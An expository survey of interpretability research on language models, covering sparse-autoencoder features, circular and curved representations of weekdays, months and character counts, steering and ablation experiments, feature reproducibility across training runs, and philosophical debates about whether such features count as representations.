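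In one group, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order. Another group had the months in order, and a third had the years of the twentieth century. The weekday and month circles also appeared in Mistral 7B, a larger model. The circles were clearest in the second and third directions of greatest variation. The first direction mostly reflected how strongly the features fired, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

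One of the researchers later wrote that of about 2,000 groups in Mistral, only the weekdays and months looked clearly interesting. The team could not tell whether structures like these are rare or whether their method misses most of them, for instance because they looked at two-dimensional slices of higher-dimensional shapes.

To find out whether models use the circles, the team wrote 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is not enough for a model to do calendar arithmetic.

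For the two models that could do the task, the team intervened on the token that names the day or month. They found the plane in which its activation vectors formed a circle, then moved the point for one day to the position of another, such as from Monday to Friday. To remove any other trace of Monday, they replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the one for Friday almost as effectively as copying in the whole vector from a Friday prompt.

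The circle from SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. On Mistral's layer 8, it moved the gap between the old and new answers' scores to $-2.01$, compared with $-2.58$ for the fitted circle, where lower means a stronger effect. When both layer 8 circles were applied to layer 6, the fitted one stopped working, but the SAE circle still reached $-2.32$. This is good evidence that the group of weekday features marks out a plane that the network uses.

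Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions that match no real day, including inside the circle, and concluded that Mistral uses the point's angle to determine the day. In a separate test, the point for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and the point for "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday.

None of this shows that the network uses the *order* of the days. Later layers could use a lookup table to read the circle, and moving the point from Monday to Friday would still change the answer in the same way. Shea describes this possibility for neural networks in general. If later processing divides activation space into regions and ignores differences within each one, the regions are just symbols and the distances between them have no meaning.

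### Two days from Monday

An obvious way to use the order would be to turn the circle, like the imaginary circle network. With Monday at $(1, 0)$, moving two days on means a turn of two sevenths of a circle, or about 103 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos 103^\circ & -\sin 103^\circ \\ \sin 103^\circ & \cos 103^\circ \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 \\ 0.97 \end{pmatrix}$$

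The result is Wednesday's position. Small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic compute with circles, so it was natural to expect language models to do the same.

We can test whether the network works by rotation. On a circle of twelve months, 3 steps and 15 steps from the same starting point end in the same place, so a network that worked by rotation would retain no information about which number of steps it had taken.

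Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B computes an ordinary sum before converting it to a month. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The team showed this by copying the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an ordinary sum. The model then gave the predicted total in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never named a month. Totals of 3 and 15, which both mean March, produced different numbers. Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a month question, made the model answer "February". In many of the questions it got wrong, the model had computed the right total but failed to convert it.

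The addition does involve circles, but they represent ordinary decimal numbers. The model records a total by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, among others. On the circle that repeats every 10 steps, 14 lies at 144 degrees and 2 at 72 degrees, although both correspond to February. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent.

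The calendar circles appear before and after this step. Feucht and colleagues found the circle for the starting day at the token that names that day. At the last token, where the model does the addition, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

By layer 28, the curve for the answer affects the model's output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved the activation vector in small steps along the curve from one day to another. The model's probabilities passed through the days between in order. When they moved in a straight line between the same two points, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. They also compared distances between days in the activations with distances between the model's probability distributions over days. The correlation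 was 0.99 for distances measured along the curve and 0.89 for straight-line distances.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, whose interventions changed which day went into the calculation. On this account, Llama reads the day from one circle and places its answer on another, but computes the sum elsewhere. The account is based on one model, and Mistral may work differently.

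Even a true rotation would make the calendar circles at most an organised family, as with the imaginary circle network. The addition neurons do not change this, since they combine a month and a number into a total, much as Shea's neurons add two firing rates. Asking how many months there are between July and September would be a better test, because the model would have to relate two months to each other. Feucht and colleagues say such questions are outside the scope of their work.

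### Counting characters in a line

When a model continues text wrapped to a fixed width, it has to compare two quantities: the space left on the line and the length of the next word. If the word will not fit, the model must predict a line break. It receives only a list of tokens, so it has to keep count of the characters to know how much space is left. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, the lines are up to 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42, so "tin" would fit but "aluminum" with its full stop would not.

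The features came from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of them tracked the number of characters since the last line break. One fired from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider at higher counts. For most counts, two of the ten were active.

The team then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. Rebuilding the vectors from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Together the features cover the curve, and the relative strengths of the two active ones indicate the count's position on it. A linear probe could also predict the count almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.985), although the counts do not lie on a straight line.

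The network depends on these six dimensions. Removing them made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the one for another count made the model behave as if the line were longer or shorter.

To find how much room is left, the model must compare the count with the line's width. The tokens for earlier line breaks carry the width on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, compare the two. Before a head's matrices act on them, the vectors for a count and a width have a low cosine similarity, at most about 0.25. Within a boundary head, the vector for a count aligns almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

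A simplified version shows why a curve helps. Put counts and widths on a circle at 2 degrees per character, and let the head turn each count forward by another 10 degrees. For a count $i$ and a width $w$, the dot product is then

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (w - i - 5)\big)$$

A count of 42 in a line of 50 and a count of 62 in a line of 70 both score 0.99, because each leaves 8 characters. A count of 20 in a line of 50 scores only 0.64. If the model stored both numbers along a single direction, the head could only multiply them. A count of 60 in a line of 100 would then score 6,000 and a count of 42 in a line of 50 only 2,100, although the second line is much closer to full.

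The model uses several heads with different offsets, because a single head may respond in much the same way with 5 characters left as with 17. Their outputs add up to a finer estimate of the characters left. The model then places this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so that a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that do not.

This is the best candidate so far for a structural representation in a language model. The count and the width are active at the same time, a component responds to the relation between them, and that relation stands for the distance to the edge of the line. Getting that distance right helps the model predict line breaks, as Williams's condition for exploiting a correspondence requires.

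The structural reading still seems better than saying that the head merely combines two organised families, as the addition neurons do, by taking in a count and a width and outputting their difference. An attention score depends on the relation between two vectors, and it is hard to describe what the head does without mentioning that relation.

This result is limited for SAE-style features, though. The ten counting features are an organised family, but the head compares a count with a width and never compares two of those features with each other.

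Nor does a comparison always need a curve. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The numbers lay on a curve in its activations, but the model used only their positions along single directions. An attention head copied the first number to the second number's token, giving the sum

$$\mathbf{v}_1 f_1(y_1) + \mathbf{v}_2 f_2(y_2)$$

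where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ turn each number into a strength. Some neurons compared the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combined the results. When the team copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. What it had taken over was the verdict that the first number is larger, and not the number 60.

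So the same kind of curve can be essential to one task and unused in another. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to comparison and accept that addition may use more of the geometry. We therefore need to ask separately for each task whether a network uses an arrangement.

### What one feature on a curve stands for

When a network does use a curve, it is not obvious what a single feature on that curve represents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of known shapes, such as spheres and Möbius strips, and varied how many features could be active at once. Most of the team works at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes three outcomes.

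In shattering, each feature covers its own small spot, so a feature on a temperature curve would be a detector for a narrow range of temperatures. The width of that range would depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

In compact capture, a few features cover the whole shape together, and each acts as a coordinate. To see how strange such a feature can be, take the seven days on a circle and raise the circle to a height of 2 in a third dimension, which roughly gives the cone in GPT-2. Let three features have the decoder directions $(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi, 1)$, with $\varphi$ equal to 0, 120 and 240 degrees. They can rebuild the day at angle $\theta$ exactly if each has the activation

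$$\tfrac{2}{3}\big(1 + \cos(\theta - \varphi)\big)$$

On Monday, at 0 degrees, the activations are 1.33, 0.33 and 0.33. On Thursday they are 0.07, 1.22 and 0.72. All three features fire on every day of the week, so none of them detects a particular day, and the day can be identified only from all three activations together. Someone who labelled the first feature from its top examples might well call it "Monday", because it fires most strongly on that day.

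The third outcome is dilution, in which features cover overlapping regions of different sizes and several help rebuild each point. The team found dilution in real language models. On a temperature curve in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" fires at one end and one about extreme heat fires at the other. Both labels are fair, but neither shows that the features belong to one scale.

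In the artificial data, which mixed shapes in 128 dimensions, compact capture worked best with about four active features and got worse with fewer or more. The same curve can therefore yield features that act as detectors or coordinates, depending on how the researcher trains the SAE. If the network uses the curve, the variable it uses is the position along the curve, and a single feature only partly specifies that position.

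Dilution also makes it harder to find the features that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features by direction, but Bhalla and colleagues warn that similar directions may not be enough, and look instead for features whose firing is statistically linked. These include features that fire together less often than chance would predict. For example, the features for cold and extreme heat would rarely fire on the same token, which suggests that they cover different parts of one scale. This may explain why Engels and colleagues found nothing of interest when they grouped features that fire together.

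### Changing the geometry alone

Most of the interventions so far changed which day or count the activations encoded. They show that the network uses those activations, but they would also affect a network that only detected each value and ignored how the values were arranged. A direct test would rearrange the values while keeping each as easy to decode as before.

High probe accuracy cannot replace this test. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, points out that a linear probe uses only a few directions, so the activations can trace any shape in the others without affecting its accuracy. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes decoded the size of numbers well even though the activations formed no clean curve. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) separates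 four parts of a geometric claim about arithmetic: a subspace, a curve inside it, the concept the curve belongs to, and an effect on the output. A probe's accuracy settles only the part about the subspace.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, came closer to changing geometry alone. They added a small set of weights to Llama 3.1 8B and trained them to move the model's activations towards ideal positions on the decimal circles, without taking the model's answers into account. Accuracy on 1,074 month questions, many with large totals, rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent after ordinary training on the correct answers. For line breaks, the method reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but ordinary training reduced it further, to 4.6.

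The tidier circles do not seem to explain the better sums on their own. When the team copied the tidied positions into the original model, prompt by prompt, and left the rest of each activation vector alone, accuracy was 37.3 per cent, almost the same as before. Copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training towards the ideal geometry had evidently changed something else too, and the improvement depended on that change. The training also pulled the activations for each value into tighter clusters, which probably made the values easier to decode.

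A similar difficulty affects *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026). It describes training a model so that changing one hidden factor of a task shifts the activations in the same direction, whatever the other factors are. The model's inferences improved, which the paper treats as evidence that the geometry matters. The effect was weakest, and not statistically significant, when the training applied only to the lower layers. But after the training, decoders fitted in some conditions also worked better in others. The information had become easier to use, so we cannot credit the improvement to the geometry alone.

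The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could slightly rotate the curve of character counts within the space where a head compares it with line widths. Every count would be as easy to decode as before, but the head should respond too early or too late. Rotating the curve of line widths by the same amount should correct the error. If the head instead recognised particular counts and particular widths separately, the second rotation should only increase the error.

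## What steering shows

To steer a network, researchers add a direction to its activations or fix the strength of a feature, then see how the output changes. Steering can show whether later layers respond to the feature, which a record of when it fires cannot. If forcing a feature on changes the output as its label suggests, the label probably describes something the network can use. How much more we can conclude depends on how strongly the researchers steered and what else they changed in the process.

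### Clamping the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by "clamping" features, which means holding them at a chosen value. At a layer halfway through the model, they split each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They set one feature in the reconstruction to a value $\alpha$, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result. They did this at every token. Because the error goes back in unchanged, almost everything cancels, and the new vector is

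$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

On text where the feature is off, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero, so clamping just adds $\alpha\mathbf{d}_i$ and the encoder has no influence on the result. Steering therefore tests the decoder direction, whereas most labels describe what the encoder responds to.

When the team held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum activation in the SAE's training data, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Holding a feature for transport infrastructure at 5 times its maximum changed the model's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store from "walk" to "walk across the bridge".

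The team also steered the feature for errors in code. Clamping it high on correct code made the model invent an error message, while clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict what the code would have produced without the bug.

Templeton and colleagues consider the steering results compelling evidence that their labels match how the model uses the features. They labelled each feature from texts that activate it, then steered the model on texts that don't, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But these were selected demonstrations, so we can't infer from them how often a feature's label matches its effect.

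### From an effect to a use

Forcing the bridge feature on makes the model talk about the bridge, but this does not show that the model ordinarily uses the feature to represent that a text is about the bridge. Similarly, if an electrician connects a battery to a loose wire and a doorbell rings, the wire leads to the bell, but the button by the door may use a different wire.

Steering results call for caution partly because the interventions are often so strong. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, when several related features would normally be active together. At around 100 times a feature's observed maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

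*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations away from those that occur naturally. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but "pernicious" if it produces the expected behaviour through a mechanism that ordinary inputs never use.

Overlap between directions is one way this could happen. Suppose a later component reads a direction $\mathbf{r}$ whose cosine similarity with the feature's decoder direction is 0.1, and the feature's natural maximum is $m$. At that maximum, the feature adds $0.1m$ to the component's reading, and a negative bias could cancel this interference. At 10 times the maximum, it adds $m$, as much as a feature pointing exactly along $\mathbf{r}$ would add at its own natural maximum of $m$. Steering then changes the output through a connection that may have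 no effect at ordinary strengths.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden mechanisms into four language models to see whether researchers could detect them. Each mechanism had a threshold just above the highest reading it received on any test prompt, so it stayed inactive unless an intervention pushed the activations further. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". For some interventions, the expected answer flipped when Liu and Chen switched off a planted mechanism, which showed that the intervention had produced that answer only through the mechanism.

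On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far the altered activations are from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting these cases, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46. A better test held later neurons within the range they show in ordinary runs with the same answer and checked whether the effect survived. This test had AUCs of at least 0.82 when the planted mechanism drove neurons outside that range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within it.

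In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of intervention on the verb task. Liu and Chen had designed that intervention to exclude the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The low figures are reassuring, but none of these interventions clamped an SAE feature at 10 times its maximum activation.

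### Features that read and features that write

A feature could matter for what it detects in the text or for what it adds to the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call these input features and output features and devise a score for each role. For every feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it were fed directly into the model's output step.

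The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the score is the increase in

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

They scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

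One feature from layer 8 of the smaller model, which fires on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the team amplified it strongly after "She saw a", the model repeated "school" many times. A feature from layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the team amplified it moderately, the model produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

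Arad and colleagues count the "primary" feature as a steering failure because the model did not write fluently about the intended concept. But the result is what we would expect if the feature were a detector that the network uses. If the feature indicates that the current word is "primary", later layers should predict what usually follows that word, such as "school". Features with high scores for both roles behaved similarly. For example, one for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

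The scores are less informative about features like the bridge feature, which came from the middle of its model and responds to its subject in many languages. Both scores use a list of single tokens, so a feature can score low on both and still contribute to some intermediate step.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with simpler methods on a much larger scale. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they used the automatic labels of 500 SAE features as concepts. They steered the model toward each concept while it answered ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

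Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, while steering with SAE features scored 0.165. Steering with the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept scored 0.239. In an earlier informal comparison, Templeton and colleagues had found that features steered Claude 3 Sonnet better than such difference vectors in five of seven cases. But they had chosen cases where the feature worked, and they built each vector from only a few examples.

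The scores for steering are more informative next to the scores for detection:

| Direction | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing features for how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. The linear probe, though one of the best detectors, was one of the worst ways to steer.

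For example, suppose a property of strength $s$ affects only the first of two numbers, but both numbers also contain the same noise $n$, so the activation vector is $(s+n,\ n)$. The direction $(1, -1)$ is a perfect detector, because its dot product with the vector is exactly $s$. But the property moves activations along $(1, 0)$, so steering along $(1, -1)$ would also change the second number, which the property does not affect.

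An inaccurate label can also make a feature score poorly on steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. Arad and colleagues repeated part of the test on the larger model and dropped features with low output scores. The average steering score rose to 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. Filtering accounts for only part of what they describe as a two- to threefold improvement, because their own scores before filtering were already 0.293 and 0.387.

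In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They matched each tag to the features that fired most selectively on posts with that tag. On several forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had in the original benchmark, though prompting still worked better. Their procedure included a filter based on Arad and colleagues' output score, but removing it made only a modest difference. Features chosen for detecting a concept therefore also tended to produce that concept in the model's output.

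The two sets of results may be compatible. Text about baseball usually continues with more about baseball, so a state that indicates the topic should also promote it, whereas the word "primary" is seldom followed by another "primary". A feature's input label may therefore predict its steering effect well for topics and badly for words, even when the network uses both kinds of feature.

Overlap between feature directions may also explain some steering successes. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features whose directions are close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well. If several features have the same effect because their directions are similar, that effect is weak evidence for any one feature's label.

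### Coffins, robins and soccer

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Anthropic's claims on the openly available model Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs for all 32 layers. A feature for coffee in layer 18 behaved as claimed. It fired on English, German and Japanese text about coffee, and when they amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

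Amplifying other features had less predictable effects. With a coefficient of 1 (0 leaves the model unchanged), a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a coefficient of 2. A feature labelled as being about pigeons and airborne topics changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and the model still gave the robin at higher coefficients. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8.

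A second feature labeled "coffee", in layer 29, fired on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When the team suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The steering result is consistent with the firing pattern, and only the label is wrong. The choice of "casket" also suggests that the feature affects the word's spelling but not its meaning.

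Ronge and colleagues present individual examples and do not estimate how common such failures are. They also cannot always tell whether the feature, its label or the steering is at fault. The soccer and robin results would make sense if weak steering mainly affected a direction that many sports or many birds share, but the experiments did not test this. The examples show that a researcher who tries one prompt at one strength can easily misjudge what a feature does.

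### A false signal or a pushed firing pin

Ronge and colleagues adopt a working definition from Freiesleben: part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. This definition would not satisfy Ramsey, because the firing pin in his example passes a similar test. Moving the pin by hand fires the gun.

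If a clamped feature misrepresents something, it differs in an important way from a firing pin pushed by hand, which nobody would say misrepresents the trigger. To decide whether the feature does misrepresent something, we can ask whether the model's behaviour would be appropriate if the feature's supposed content were true.

The bridge feature does poorly on this test. Suppose its content is that the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. That would be false in a conversation about something else, and even if it were true, it would not follow that the speaker is a bridge. The model may have claimed to be the bridge because the team clamped the feature at every token, including those that refer to the model itself, or because clamping promoted anything related to the bridge.

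The code-error feature is a better candidate. When it was clamped to a negative value, the model predicted the output the faulty program would have produced without its bug. That output differs from program to program, so the feature's direction cannot contain it, and the model had to compute it from the rest of the code. We would expect this effect if later layers had received the false information that the code had no bug. Similarly, clamping an addition feature while the model processed code that does something else made the model treat that code as if it added numbers.

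A firing pin has the same effect every time it is pushed, but the effect of these features depends on the surrounding code, and their content helps explain how. That makes "misrepresentation" a useful description. Ramsey could still reply that each feature is only a relay in a complicated machine, and that the complexity lies elsewhere.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can give a state the job of carrying certain information. If so, the state fails at that job when someone forces it on while the condition it should indicate is absent. This argument is strongest at activation strengths that occurred during training. If someone bends the needle of a fuel gauge far past "full", it seems more natural to say that the gauge is broken than that it is reporting an extremely full tank. The same may be true of the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum activation.

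### Whether an output feature is a command

The "hair" feature may be an instruction to write "hair" rather than a description of the text. Instructions cannot be true or false, so forcing such a feature on would not make it misrepresent anything.

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks when a state that shapes behaviour is a representation and when it is a mere "trigger". Ward thinks a motor neuron in the spinal cord causes a muscle to contract when it fires, but does not represent a command to contract, just as the heart does not tell the blood to distribute oxygen.

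Ward compares this with a state in the premotor cortex that makes a monkey grasp an object. The same state can lead to different finger movements, depending on the object's shape and where the hand starts. Calling the state a representation of grasping helps explain how the monkey achieves the same outcome in different conditions. Ward therefore requires that a directive state be decouplable from any particular behaviour, which means it could bring about its outcome in more than one way. The state must also make a specific contribution, so that small changes to it make small changes to the outcome.

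By this standard, the "hair" feature looks like a trigger. It comes from a late layer, and its direct effect is to raise the probability of a few forms of one word. The rest of the model produces the fluent sentence around that word. Lindsey and colleagues' "say a capital" features are more promising because they contribute to the same kind of outcome, naming a capital, through different words.

The bridge feature might also pass, since a model can bring up the bridge in many ways. Researchers could test this by blocking the phrase "Golden Gate" while they clamp the feature. If the model then described a red suspension bridge in San Francisco, the effect would not depend on particular words. But a state that only indicated the topic could have the same flexible effect. Ward allows that a state can both describe and direct, so passing the test would not show that the bridge feature is only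 a command. The requirement of a specific contribution is also a problem for features like the tennis one, where a small increase in strength replaced one sport with another.

One objection is that the answer depends on how finely we divide up behaviour. If writing "hair" and writing "hairs" are different behaviours, almost any output feature can achieve its outcome in several ways, and so can a motor neuron, which releases its chemical signal at several points on the muscle. Ward considers two replies but doesn't fully work out either. Which differences matter might depend on what the explanation is for, or two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently.

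The second reply suits networks better, because researchers can examine the later layers. If the output step adds the "hair" feature's contribution to the scores of a few tokens in the same way every time, the network makes no flexible use of the feature that would justify calling it a "command". Later steps do use the "say a capital" features flexibly, combining them with whichever state is active.

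### Removing and swapping features

Researchers avoid the largest pushes if they switch off a feature that is already active. This is called ablation, and it changes the activation vector to

$$\mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

so it removes only what the feature was contributing on that text. Templeton and colleagues did this for every active feature on the prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features whose removal did most to reduce the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers.

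Choosing the most active features would have missed these features. The California feature was the 97th most active on the prompt, and the Lakers feature was the 70th. Across this prompt and one about a man who wants to be alone, the correlation between how strongly a feature fired and how much its removal mattered was just 0.12.

The effects also depended on the question. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features again mattered most, but removing the California feature made little difference. We would expect this if the model uses the California feature for the state and not just for anything to do with Bryant. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and that the same analysis of other prompts often gave less clear results.

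Ablation can make a feature seem unimportant even though the network normally uses it, because the rest of the network may compensate for the loss. Ablation can also mislead when a feature matters because of something its label does not mention. For example, Chanin and colleagues' feature for "short" mattered for spelling only because it had absorbed the S direction.

A swap tests a more specific prediction, because it replaces one piece of content with another. For example, when Texas features are swapped for California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce the right capital. Exchanging one weekday for another on a circle is a similar test. Swaps can involve large changes, though. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* notes that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15.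 The best evidence would come from swaps at the strengths the features have on ordinary text.

In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), transformers learned to predict sequences produced by interacting agents, and their activations came to encode a belief state for each agent, roughly a set of probabilities about its hidden condition. The researchers replaced one agent's belief state with one from another sequence and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives for the new combination of beliefs. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the encoded information than a change of topic would be, because researchers can calculate in advance how much each probability should move if the activations encode the proposed content. However, the belief states were not SAE features, and researchers can rarely calculate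 such exact predictions for ordinary language.

Even a swap between natural values can create an unnatural combination. After the change from Texas to California, the Dallas features were still active, which would be unusual in a text about California's capital. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating a swap in many contexts, including some where the new combination occurs in ordinary text, and checking whether the effect changes with the context as it should if the features have the proposed content.

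## Whether the same features turn up again, and whether the network needs them

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If its features belong to the network, we might expect a second SAE, trained on the same activations with a different seed, to find them again. We might also expect an SAE to do worse on an untrained network, and a trained network to keep working when we replace its activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

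### Two runs on the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs of about 33,000 features each on an MLP layer of the small model Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. Features have no fixed order, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a single feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

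Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30 per cent were shared. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Shared features were easier to explain on average, but many of the unshared ones also had good explanations. One unshared feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of just 0.10, fired on single characters inside longer words. Either the second run missed the citation feature, or it divided the same text among its features differently.

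The amount of overlap depends on how researchers train the SAE. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it, and longer training increased it. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs did. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, had found over 90 per cent of features shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

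According to Google DeepMind, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. When features from neighbouring layers of that collection match, the shared starting weights may be part of the reason.

### When a sparse code has only one answer

A problem is identifiable if only one answer fits the data. When the directions of a sparse code are known, each vector has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active directions, provided that every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. If a vector had two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions, with nonzero coefficients, that adds up to zero. Linear independence rules this out.

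The weekday circle fails this condition. Since Tuesday lies midway between Monday and Wednesday,

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{Mon}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{Wed}} \approx 1.25\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{Tue}}$$

A vector in this direction could represent a strong Tuesday, or Monday and Wednesday together. If an SAE can use two features, training favours neither interpretation unless the loss also penalises the number or strength of active features.

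An SAE has to learn the directions as well as the strengths, which requires more from the data. Real text does not meet the conditions in the uniqueness proof by Peng and colleagues, because many combinations of atoms occur rarely or never. Real dictionaries also do not reconstruct activations exactly, so several may be about equally good.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on a random part of the data approaches the same features as one trained on all of it if four conditions hold. The two SAEs must have the same training objective, there must be enough data for the average loss to settle, training must reach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of its features. More data cannot make the best solution unique if it isn't.

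In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million, but only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Two SAEs can therefore reach similar reconstruction quality with mostly different features.

Paulo and Belrose blame local optima, which are solutions that no small change would improve even though a better one may exist elsewhere. In that case, there may still be one best dictionary that a better training method could find. This differs from a lack of identifiability, where several dictionaries are equally good and better training cannot choose between them.

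### "Not unique" and "not real"

Two surveyors can map the same town with different axes, one using north and east and the other using axes turned by 30 degrees. They will record different coordinates for the church but agree on its distance from the station. The town and its distances are real even though the choice of axes is not unique, and the only mistake would be to treat an axis as part of the town.

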